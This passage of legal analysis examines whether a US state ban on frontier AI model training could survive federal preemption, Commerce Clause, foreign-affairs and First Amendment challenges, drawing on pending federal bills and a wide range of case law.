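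Section 9(b) would be more likely to void a moderate law than a flat ban. A state might amend the example statute to allow training by any developer whose safety measures an independent expert or a state agency had approved. That change would help the statute in Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia, where state courts look for evidence that a restriction is necessary. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of outside checks includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of training, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) would therefore probably void the permit system but not the flat ban. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that result, and they could fix it by rewriting either half.

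Conflict preemption is the greater danger to the ban. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend development of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding on current facts, and a company could challenge a final order in court. A developer would argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that Congress had chosen a careful middle course of temporary orders against particular models, and that a permanent state ban on all frontier models would defeat that approach. The developer could add that the bill defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's risks against its benefits, and that the example statute doesn't take benefits into account.

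The state would reply that section 8 is the exclusive means of restricting a dangerous model only for federal officials. The drafters wrote that limit out in detail and did not mention states. The secretary's failure to suspend a training run would also not be a federal license to carry it out, much as White reasoned that finding reactors safe to build did not amount to ordering their construction. But California could rely on an explicit clause that preserved state authority over nuclear power for purposes other than safety, and the FRONTIER Act's list of preserved powers doesn't include banning training. The sponsors also say in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that they want to protect the public without undermining American innovation. The example statute would have somewhat better than even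 odds of surviving, and Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that either preserves or preempts state training bans.

### A federal regulator with power to approve models

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader plan that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. How much of the example statute survived would depend on the override's exact wording. But a regulator that examined models before release would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission far more than anything in the FRONTIER Act does, so a developer could argue field preemption even where the express clause did not cover the state law.

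Courts have split over whether a state may ban something that a federal safety agency has approved. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, an opioid painkiller, a few months after the Food and Drug Administration approved it. A federal judge blocked the ban, reasoning that letting states overrule the agency's safety judgments would undermine its work. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), however, a federal appeals court let West Virginia enforce its abortion restrictions against a maker of the abortion pill mifepristone, although the agency had approved the drug and set detailed conditions for its use. West Virginia was regulating abortion, and did not claim to judge the pill's safety better than the agency had. A state that banned AI training because it thought a federal regulator too lax would be closer to Massachusetts's position.

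Federal oversight could therefore leave residents less protected than they are now. If Congress created a weak regulator and gave it exclusive authority over AI safety, a state could not ban training for safety reasons or make up for the regulator's failures. The state might still justify a ban on other grounds, such as electricity prices, but a court could reject that justification if committee transcripts showed that legislators were motivated by safety.

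### Floor preemption

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Axios had predicted that if they did, the party's own AI framework would probably replace the Obernolte–Trahan deal. Also in November, Trahan herself proposed floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. Much federal environmental law works this way. Under the Clean Air Act, a state may generally set stricter limits on a factory's emissions than the federal government does.

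This approach would suit a state ban best. A ban on all frontier training is stricter than any set of conditions on it, and a developer that does no training in the state can't violate a federal training rule there. A developer could still argue that "stricter" means a tougher version of the same requirement, such as more frequent audits, and that a ban is a different kind of law. It could also cite *Geier*, in which the Supreme Court found a conflict even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving lawsuits under state law. Both objections are weaker than those available under the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could resolve them by stating that states may prohibit training as well as regulate it.

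A federal floor would leave developers facing different rules in each state, so the industry would fight it. Any bill would also need the signature of a president who has spent the past year trying to get rid of state AI laws.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a federal bill with the same aim as the example statute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and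 companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors' summary does not mention state law. They had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the text contained no preemption clause, federal law would not override a state ban during the pause. Companies could easily obey both laws by stopping training, and a state that punished training would be helping Congress achieve its goal. States and the federal government already punish much of the same conduct, including most drug dealing.

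A state ban would face legal trouble once the pause ended. The new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, from development to use, and would approve some of them. A developer with its approval would argue that Congress had created a complete federal system that left no role for the states. *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956) would support that argument. The Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not prosecute a Communist for plotting to overthrow the federal government, because Congress had taken over the subject, even though the state and federal laws had the same purpose. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking an international ban, which would add a foreign policy argument against separate state policies.

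Displacing state bans would be a strange result for a bill whose sponsors consider superintelligence too dangerous to build. The sponsors could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves any state law at least as strict as the federal one.

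## May a state act to protect the whole world?

A sponsor of New York's RAISE Act said the state needed the bill to keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe". Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, quotes the remark in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* as a tacit admission that New York wants to regulate beyond its borders. Supporters of a state training ban would face the same charge, because most victims of the catastrophe they fear would live outside the state.

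The charge is mostly wrong for a law like the example statute. A state may protect its own residents from a worldwide danger even if everyone else would benefit too. Its legal position would be weaker if it asked a judge to count the benefit to outsiders, or if it passed the ban to influence what other countries do.

### Nonresident shareholders

Illinois once required anyone making a public offer for the shares of certain companies to register the offer with the state 20 business days in advance. Its secretary of state could block an offer as unfair. In January 1979 MITE Corporation, a Delaware company based in Connecticut, offered $28 a share for Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company, about $4 more than the market price. MITE did not comply with the law and sued to overturn it. Only 27 percent of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois.

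The Supreme Court struck down an Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Justice Byron White wrote for five justices that Illinois could protect local investors but had "no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders". Where the law burdened deals outside Illinois, he found "nothing to be weighed in the balance" in its favor. He also thought the benefits to Illinois residents were mostly speculative, partly because federal law already gave them similar protections.

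An AI company would argue that the same goes for nonresidents in general. On that view, a state would have to justify a costly ban solely by its own residents' small share of the safety benefit. Frazier and Langrée make a related argument about the police power. They say courts have upheld quarantines because a quarantine applies to a particular place and directly reduces a known threat to the people there. By contrast, they call the protection that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give residents "diffuse at best".

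Frazier goes further in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* and in his 2025 statement to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*. He argues that the Constitution makes the federal government alone responsible for dangers to the stability of the whole country, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and that the states don't take on that responsibility when Congress fails to act. He also argues that a state's authority ends at its border, however large the state is. Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding but no more right to direct the nation than Delaware did.

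Frazier's last argument is about consent. If legislators in Albany or Sacramento delay the best AI models, people in other states miss out on better medicine and education, and they cannot vote those legislators out. The objection is serious because it doesn't depend on doubting the danger. Frazier accepts that advanced AI poses real risks, and the larger those risks are, the stronger his case that Congress should handle them.

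### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier acknowledges that *Ross*, the 2023 decision on California's pork law, made the dormant Commerce Clause an unreliable basis for challenging evenhanded state laws. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a Cato Institute policy analysis from July 2026, he proposes that judges strike down a state law that closes off a national market, splits up regulation of a subject that needs a single national rule, or hinders a sustained federal undertaking. Judges could do this even if Congress had passed no law on the subject.

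He takes all three ideas from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State refused to let Buck run a bus line from Seattle to Portland because officials thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis found that the state's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to keep its highways safe. He also found that judging the need for interstate service was a federal matter and that the refusal defeated the purpose of federal highway spending.

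Frazier relies mainly on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) to show the need for a single national rule. Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, at a time when freight trains often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains and reassemble them on the other side of the state. The Supreme Court struck down the limit, although Congress had declined to set one of its own. Frazier sees the RAISE Act the same way, because a developer cannot afford to train one model for New York and another for California, so the strictest state would in effect govern everyone.

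The example statute would do better than the RAISE Act under this reasoning. A train from Los Angeles to New Orleans had to cross Arizona, and Buck's buses had to use Washington's highways, but a developer can train a model in any state with a suitable data center and still sell it in the state that bans training. A ban in one state therefore doesn't set the rules for training in others. But Frazier also says that data centers have become a national matter because AI and the military depend on them, and that hundreds of counties cannot be free to ban them. A judge who agreed could strike down the example statute even if Congress had passed no law on the subject.

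He also draws on *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981), a case about Iowa's ban on long double-trailer trucks, which sent those trucks through neighboring states. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that Iowa deserved no deference for promoting its own safety at its neighbors' direct expense. A training ban could similarly push a data center's noise and power demand into a neighboring state. However, it would not increase that state's share of the catastrophic risk, which is the same wherever the training happens, and a neighbor that objected could pass its own ban.

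No court has adopted the obstruction doctrine. Frazier offers it as a starting point for debate and concedes that each of its three parts rests on a handful of cases. Most of those cases are about trucks, trains and highways, which Justice Neil Gorsuch treated in *Ross* as a separate line of decisions on interstate transport. He also said that pork producers who thought their industry needed a single national rule could ask Congress for one. Denning (2023) concludes that since *Ross* the dormant Commerce Clause no longer contains a separate ban on state laws with effects elsewhere. Frazier replies that other parts of the Constitution also limit a state to its own territory, though he admits that scholars and courts disagree on which.

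### Why protecting residents is enough

White's sentence about nonresidents would be a weaker objection to a training ban than it seems. He wrote it while applying the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits and does not apply in every case. The law he was weighing could also block a sale between two people who had never been to Illinois, while the example statute applies only to computers in the state.

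Illinois could also have protected its residents separately, by regulating only the offers made to resident shareholders. A state cannot separately protect its residents from human extinction, because any measure that lowers their risk lowers everyone else's too. The benefit to outsiders is therefore a side effect of protecting residents, which is plainly a legitimate purpose.

Courts have read *MITE* narrowly since then. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law. It rejected the argument about nonresident shareholders because the law covered only Indiana corporations with a substantial number of shareholders in the state. The California Supreme Court's *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999) is closer to AI training because it concerned whether investors in other states could sue under California law over market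 manipulation carried out in California. The court accepted that *MITE* kept the state from relying on its interest in protecting nonresidents, but held that California's own interest in preventing fraud clearly outweighed any indirect burden on sales elsewhere.

Under rational-basis review, one legitimate interest is enough, so the state's lawyers could defend the example statute solely as protection for the state's residents. A sponsor's remark that the bill was meant to save everyone would not change the result.

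The New York bill's sponsors gave local reasons as well as global ones. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes warn of "existential risks to humanity", but Bores (2025) compares the bill to inspections for asbestos and lead and says that New Yorkers deserve AI's benefits without its worst risks. In the New York State Senate's *Sam Altman is Right* (2025), the two sponsors cite the OpenAI chief executive's warning that AI's ability to create biological threats is becoming significant. A worldwide epidemic would also harm New Yorkers, as COVID-19 did in the spring of 2020.

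That also weakens the objection that the benefit is diffuse, since a New Yorker's protection from a disaster doesn't shrink because people in Ohio and Belgium share it. In his testimony, Frazier lists contagions among the crises that the founders meant Congress to handle, but in their article he and Langrée give quarantine as a prime example of state power. Both are right because federal and state power overlap, so the national scale of a danger doesn't by itself take the subject away from the states.

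Frazier is right that Texans cannot vote in New York, but New Yorkers have no vote in Texas either, and a catastrophe caused by a model trained there would kill them along with everyone else. The principle of consent therefore doesn't settle which state's voters should give way. Congress represents both states and can settle the question by passing a law. Until it does, a state that regulates only conduct inside its borders intrudes on outsiders about as little as any state can.

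### Horses, pigs and moral concern

A state may also be able to count its residents' concern for others as a local interest. The best authority is *Cavel International, Inc. v. Madigan* (2007), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld Illinois's ban on horse slaughter. The ban closed a plant that had about sixty employees and killed 40,000 to 60,000 horses a year, and it protected no Illinois resident's health or safety. Judge Richard Posner held that a state has a legitimate interest in prolonging the lives of animals its people like, and that it may move toward humane treatment one step at a time. If affection for horses can justify a ban, concern for people in other states should be able to as well.

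Cavel's owners were Belgian and its customers were foreign, so the people the ban hurt had no influence in Illinois politics. For that reason, Posner wrote, the judges were "not entirely happy" about upholding the law. But he saw indifference to foreigners rather than hostility in how Illinois had passed it, and he did not think indifference was enough to strike down an evenhanded law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

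The slaughter then moved to Canada and Mexico. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that nearly as many American horses were slaughtered there in 2010 as domestic plants had killed before they closed. This would not have changed Posner's ruling, which did not depend on the ban saving any horses.

Export Law Blog's *One Man's Meat Is Another Man's Forbidden Export* points out that the judge in *Cavel* avoided ruling on the law's ban on exporting horse meat. The case therefore supports a ban on training but would be little help to a state that also barred developers from sending finished models elsewhere.

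In *Ross*, California's voters wanted to protect pigs, most of which lived in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court let their law stand, but the justices disagreed about how to treat the voters' moral reasons. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett described those reasons as an interest of people in California, but one that judges could not weigh against costs. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by three others, thought that judges sometimes have to weigh "seemingly incommensurable values" (The Washington Times, 2023).

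Justice Brett Kavanaugh accused California of imposing its moral preferences on the rest of the country and warned that other states could use its law as a blueprint, according to Howe (2023) in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*. Pro Farmer's *Supreme Court Rules on California Proposition 12 in Blow to Hog Industry* reports one of his examples, a state that bars the sale of anything made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. Some states have already tried to apply their laws to people who help residents obtain abortions elsewhere, as *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* describes. Both parties could use a theory that lets states protect outsiders by controlling conduct outside their borders, and many supporters of an AI ban would dislike some of its uses.

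Kavanaugh's examples all involve a state that uses access to its market to change how people elsewhere behave. His criticism would apply to a ban on selling models trained in other states, but not to the example statute, which would regulate only training inside the state. No majority in *Ross* decided whether concern for beings outside the state counts as a local benefit, so a state should treat moral concern as a backup to its interest in keeping its own residents alive.

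### What courts have said about climate change

Courts have already considered, in climate change cases, what a state may do about a harm that has sources and effects all over the world. The leading case is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that the state had too little at stake, because American cars produced a small share of the world's emissions and growth in China and India would probably cancel out any cut.

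Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, rejected both points. He wrote that the widely shared risks of climate change did not reduce Massachusetts's own interest, since rising seas were already taking its coastal land. He added that agencies, like legislatures, do not usually solve massive problems all at once, and that slowing a harm has value even if the harm continues. A state could use this reasoning almost directly to answer complaints that a training ban's benefit is diffuse and its effect partial.

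However, Stevens was deciding only whether Massachusetts could sue, and four justices disagreed. Greenhouse gases also accumulate, so each ton not emitted permanently lowers the total, while moving a training run to another state does not reduce the danger. His reasoning would therefore fit a ban that delayed training or reduced how much took place, but not one that merely moved it.

He also listed what Massachusetts had given up by joining the Union. It could not invade Rhode Island to force emissions cuts or negotiate a treaty with China or India, and federal law might well preempt the use of its police power to reduce emissions from cars in the state. He thus seems to have assumed that, without preemption, the police power would allow the state to reduce those emissions.

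The lower courts have since mostly let states regulate the local side of the problem. In *American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers v. O'Keeffe* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to an Oregon program that favors fuels with lower emissions, including emissions from producing them in other states. The court considered it well settled that states have a legitimate interest in fighting the effects of climate change on their residents. A state that banned AI training would likewise do best to describe its interest as protecting its residents from a worldwide danger.

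States and cities have had less success when they tried to make companies pay for emissions around the world. New York City sued five oil companies, calling climate change an existential threat, and lost in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). The appeals court called global warming a uniquely international problem that was poorly suited to state law. Frazier takes a similar view of AI. The highest courts of Hawaii and Colorado have let similar suits go ahead, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in February to review the Colorado decision. In August, a court also ruled against New York State's $75 billion charge on fossil-fuel producers.

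Frazier includes the New York charge among the laws his doctrine would forbid, because the producers did most of the extraction and refining outside New York. The example statute resembles Oregon's program more than New York's charge, and it is even more local than Oregon's, since it ignores training in other states.

### Two hundred lives or 82,000

An example helps show which legal tests depend on who benefits. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a state of 20 million people bans frontier training, and the ban cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. The ban would then save an expected 200 lives in the state and 82,000 worldwide, given a world population of 8.2 billion. If developers move their training elsewhere and this removes 90 percent of the effect, those figures fall to 20 and 8,200.

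Expected lives are an average over possible outcomes, in which the ban either prevents everyone's death or, far more probably, makes no difference. Regulators use the same kind of average for rare disasters and convert lives into money to compare them with costs. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses about $13 million per life, which gives the following values.

| Who counts | Expected lives saved if the full effect remains | Expected lives saved if 90% is lost to relocation |
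|---|---|---|
| Residents of the state | 200 ($2.6 billion) | 20 ($260 million) |
| Everyone in the world | 82,000 ($1.07 trillion) | 8,200 ($107 billion) |

A judge applying rational-basis review would not need any of these figures, because even 20 expected lives is some good for residents.

The figures could matter under the *Pike* test. Suppose a developer proved that the ban would cost the national economy $10 billion. That is more than the value for residents in either column but far less than the value for the world. If *MITE* means that only benefits to residents count, the state could lose a case that it would easily win if everyone counted.

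But if developers moved their training elsewhere, the burden and the benefit would probably both shrink, so a $10 billion burden is hard to pair with the figures in the right-hand column. A judge would also have to accept a number for a risk that nobody can measure. A company could cite *MITE* to argue that the benefit to residents is speculative, and the state could answer that the test upholds the law unless the burden is clearly excessive.

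Some justices would refuse to do the calculation. Justice Antonin Scalia once compared this kind of weighing to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy" (Jordan 2024, *Commerce in the Balance*). A state that presented the table above would make that refusal less likely, because the table puts both sides of the comparison in dollars. Its lawyers might do better to argue that legislators, not judges, should decide how much money is worth risking for the survival of the state's people.

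Texas judges look at a law's actual effect, so relocation would matter most there, and the drop from 200 lives saved to 20 would be evidence against the ban. It is unclear whether a Texas court would count lives outside Texas, since the state's leading case was about eyebrow threaders and their customers.

An opponent might also argue that the ban would make extinction more likely by pushing training toward less careful developers or to countries with weaker oversight. Under the lenient federal test, legislators may reject that prediction if they can rationally disagree with it. As a policy objection, it deserves more attention than complaints that the ban's benefits are diffuse, because it would apply even to a voter who cares only about people in the state.

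### Foreign affairs

If some training moved abroad, the federal government might object that the state was interfering with foreign policy. Frazier opened his House testimony by claiming that the nation that leads in AI will shape the future, and an administration that agreed would see a state ban as helping China. The Constitution gives foreign relations to the federal government, and courts have occasionally struck down state laws for intruding on them.

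*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon resident who died without a will and whose heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon law let foreigners inherit only if their country let Americans inherit in return and their government would not confiscate the money. Justice William Douglas found that judges applying this law were passing judgment on communist governments, and the Supreme Court held that Oregon had entered the field of foreign affairs, even though its law contradicted no treaty or federal statute. The Court has not struck down another state law solely for entering that field.

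In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a California law conflicted with the president's foreign policy. The law required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on them. President Bill Clinton had made an agreement with Germany that relied on voluntary settlements instead.

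Justice David Souter suggested in *Garamendi* that a state law might be void even without a conflict with federal policy if the state had no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility. Otherwise, a challenger would need to show a conflict, and judges would consider the strength of the state's interest. Protecting residents from death is as traditional a responsibility as a state has. A developer would therefore need to show that the ban clearly contradicted a federal policy, and that the policy rested on more than the president's wish to win the AI race. In *Medellín v. Texas*, even a treaty obligation was not enough to support President George W. Bush's order to state courts.

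In *Cavel*, Posner wrote that the result might have been different if the plant had been Europe's only source of horse meat and European governments had complained to the State Department, which had then filed a brief against the law. But the court knew only of a letter from Belgium's foreign minister asking about the bill's status. The current Justice Department would probably be glad to file such a brief against an AI ban. The brief would be most persuasive if the state hosted much of the world's frontier training, and hardly persuasive if it hosted none.

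A ban may be harder to defend in a state that hosts military work, as *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990) suggests. In 1988, Oakland's voters declared the city a nuclear-free zone through a measure that banned work on nuclear weapons, restricted the transport of radioactive materials, and limited the city's dealings with companies that made the weapons. Oakland had a major port and Army and Navy installations. The federal government sued, and a federal judge struck the measure down for intruding on federal authority over national defense and nuclear materials. Five years earlier, the Massachusetts court had upheld Cambridge's ban on nerve gas research, finding its effect on defense speculative.

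The example statute doesn't cover federal agencies, but it covers companies that train models for the military. A state could lower the risk by exempting training under a contract with the Defense Department. The exemption would leave a gap in the ban, possibly a large one, because a developer could seek military funding to qualify.

The stated purpose matters more here than it does under rational-basis review. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), a federal appeals court struck down a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers. California called it insurance regulation, a traditional state subject, but the court found that its real purpose was to make a statement about foreign affairs. A training ban would invite the same treatment if its stated purpose were to end the arms race between the United States and China, but not if it were to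 protect the lives of the state's residents, even if the preamble added that legislators hoped to make everyone safer.

A global motive does not by itself invalidate a state law. California linked its market for greenhouse gas permits to Quebec's, and the first Trump administration sued, claiming that the link interfered with foreign policy. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020 because the administration could not point to a clear conflict.

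Supporters of a ban should be most careful with a clause, attractive to many of them, that lifts the ban when China adopts an equivalent one. Reciprocity clauses are not always unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court upheld an inheritance law with one in 1947. But this clause would require state officials to decide whether the Chinese government was keeping its promise, which is close to what Oregon's judges were doing when the Court stopped them. An expiration date, or a rule ending the ban when a treaty ratified by the United States takes effect, would avoid that problem.

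## Which rights could make courts review a ban more strictly?

Federal courts apply rational-basis review only if a law burdens no specially protected right, so a developer challenging a training ban would try to show that it burdens one. The developer's strongest claim is free speech. A claimed right to do scientific research is much weaker. Montana also has a statute that protects the use of computers. Criminal laws must be clear enough for people to know what is forbidden, which would be a problem for a state that banned "superintelligence" instead of limiting the number of computing operations used in training.

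### The argument that training is speech

In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew the opinion and never issued its own. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

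In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

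All three cases were about publishing code. The example statute would let developers write, publish and discuss any training program, and would forbid only running one above a certain scale. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is more useful to a developer because it concerns making and using information. Vermont had required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell records of the doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, or drug companies could use those records to promote their products. The Supreme Court struck down the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and compared the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying or using ink. A developer would argue that a model's weights are information, that training creates them, and that training needs computing power as a magazine needs ink.

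The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the fullest version of this argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He compares the algorithms that run a model to instructions, but considers the weights an encoded collection of speech. Developers make many judgments about what goes into that collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis argues that weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. He concludes that laws targeting the size or development of language models must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly tailored law.

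Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, reaches a similar conclusion from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgment. He counts selecting training data as the same kind of choice. He also relies on the public's right to receive information, but that would be a weak argument against the example statute because residents could still use any model.

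### The argument that training is conduct

A state would answer that it is restricting an industrial process, whatever the model may later produce. That argument is consistent with *Sorrell*. Vermont lost that case because its law singled out marketing messages and drug companies as speakers. Kennedy wrote that the First Amendment doesn't bar restrictions on commerce or conduct that burden speech only incidentally.

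In the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that model weights are almost never anyone's expression, because people don't write them and can't read them. They add that developers build general models to produce nearly any statement, including many that neither the company nor the user believes. They compare AI safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

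Some defenders of SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, that would have imposed safety duties on developers, conceded that a regulator who deliberately set standards no model could meet might violate the First Amendment. A developer would quote that concession against a flat ban.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare this to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, though a city may still regulate its elevator shafts and fire exits.

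Paradis has the stronger argument that unreadable data can be speech, but his conclusion about size doesn't follow. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City made bands in Central Park use the city's sound equipment and technician to keep the noise down. Music is fully protected speech, but the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny because the city's aim had nothing to do with what the bands played. A cap on training operations resembles a limit on volume because a developer may still train on any data, as long as the model is smaller or the computers are outside the state.

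A court might even decide that the First Amendment does not apply to the ban. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore where customers were soliciting prostitutes, without applying any First Amendment test, because the illegal conduct expressed nothing. The Court made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota had done with a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Developers could argue that the phrase "general-purpose AI model" in the example statute singles them out in this way, since such models mostly produce language. The state could reply that it chose the phrase because broad abilities make a model dangerous. It could also delete the phrase, but the ban would then cover very large models that only forecast weather or predict protein structures.

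### The O'Brien test

Many judges would avoid this question by assuming that training has some expressive element and applying the test for conduct that mixes action with expression. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The law must be within the government's power and must further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. It must also restrict speech no more than is essential to that interest.

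The example statute is within the state's power if the police power covers it, and *Mugler* and *Kidd* suggest that it does.

The state's interest is plainly substantial, since courts have accepted much weaker ones, including energy conservation and access to broadcast television. But in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said that the government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its law will directly and materially reduce them. Evidence that hardly matters under rational-basis review would therefore become important. A judge would want to see Anthropic's risk reports, METR's reviews and expert testimony, and would let the company respond.

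The state's best precedent on uncertain evidence is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it banned in the United States, partly because China might obtain data on 170 million American users. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under a test like O'Brien's even though it was unclear whether China had ever used the app to collect such data. The justices said lawmakers often have to forecast events without complete evidence. However, they were deferring to Congress on national security, and a state legislature could expect less deference.

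Developers' ability to move training elsewhere is a more serious problem at this step. A state with no large data centers, in particular, could hardly show that its ban would materially reduce the risk.

The requirement that the interest be unrelated to expression favors the state, because a limit on training operations applies regardless of what a model says. But if sponsors wrote in the bill that AI spreads propaganda or offensive opinions, a developer would argue that the ban was aimed at speech. In *O'Brien*, the justices refused to strike down the law over an alleged bad motive based on remarks in Congress, but in *Sorrell*, Kennedy used Vermont's formal findings against the state. A state should therefore confine its findings to what a model might do, such as attacking computer systems or escaping its operators' control.

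The last step would be the hardest for the state. The Supreme Court doesn't require the least restrictive law possible, but in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) it struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures. A developer would ask why the state had not tried mandatory testing, security rules or permits before banning training. The state would need to explain in the legislative record that tests cannot yet detect every dangerous ability and that safeguards may fail. METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards would support the second point. The state could also point out that the restriction on expression is small because the developer can still train elsewhere, but that again invites the objection that the ban achieves little.

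A state would probably pass the test if it had compiled a careful record, but probably not if it had held only one afternoon of hearings before adopting the ban.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to survive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". That is nearly the reverse of *Clover Leaf*, where the state could win if the question was debatable. Mark and Scher are more hopeful, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the justices upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills without proof of an imminent attack. But in that case the justices relied on the federal government's judgment about foreign threats. A flat state ban would probably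 fail strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher also warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium comes close to a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. Courts almost never allow one. A federal judge did in 1979, when he stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another paper printed similar information. Section 3 of the example statute, which lets a court halt training, would be the part most vulnerable to this challenge.

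Permits might fit the danger better than a flat ban, and Mark and Scher expect courts to accept them if officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, and if a company can appeal. But the FRONTIER Act would be more likely to preempt permits than to preempt a flat ban.

### What courts have decided about AI and speech

No court appears to have ruled on whether training a model is speech. The recent cases concern what models produce, or what companies must disclose about them.

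In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit, holding only that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage. The law firm Mintz (2025) overstated this as a ruling that AI output is not protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her view. Also in 2025, a court blocked much of a California law against deceptive election material, including AI-generated images of candidates, on First Amendment grounds (MPR News (2026)). Unlike the example statute, that law restricted political speech directly.

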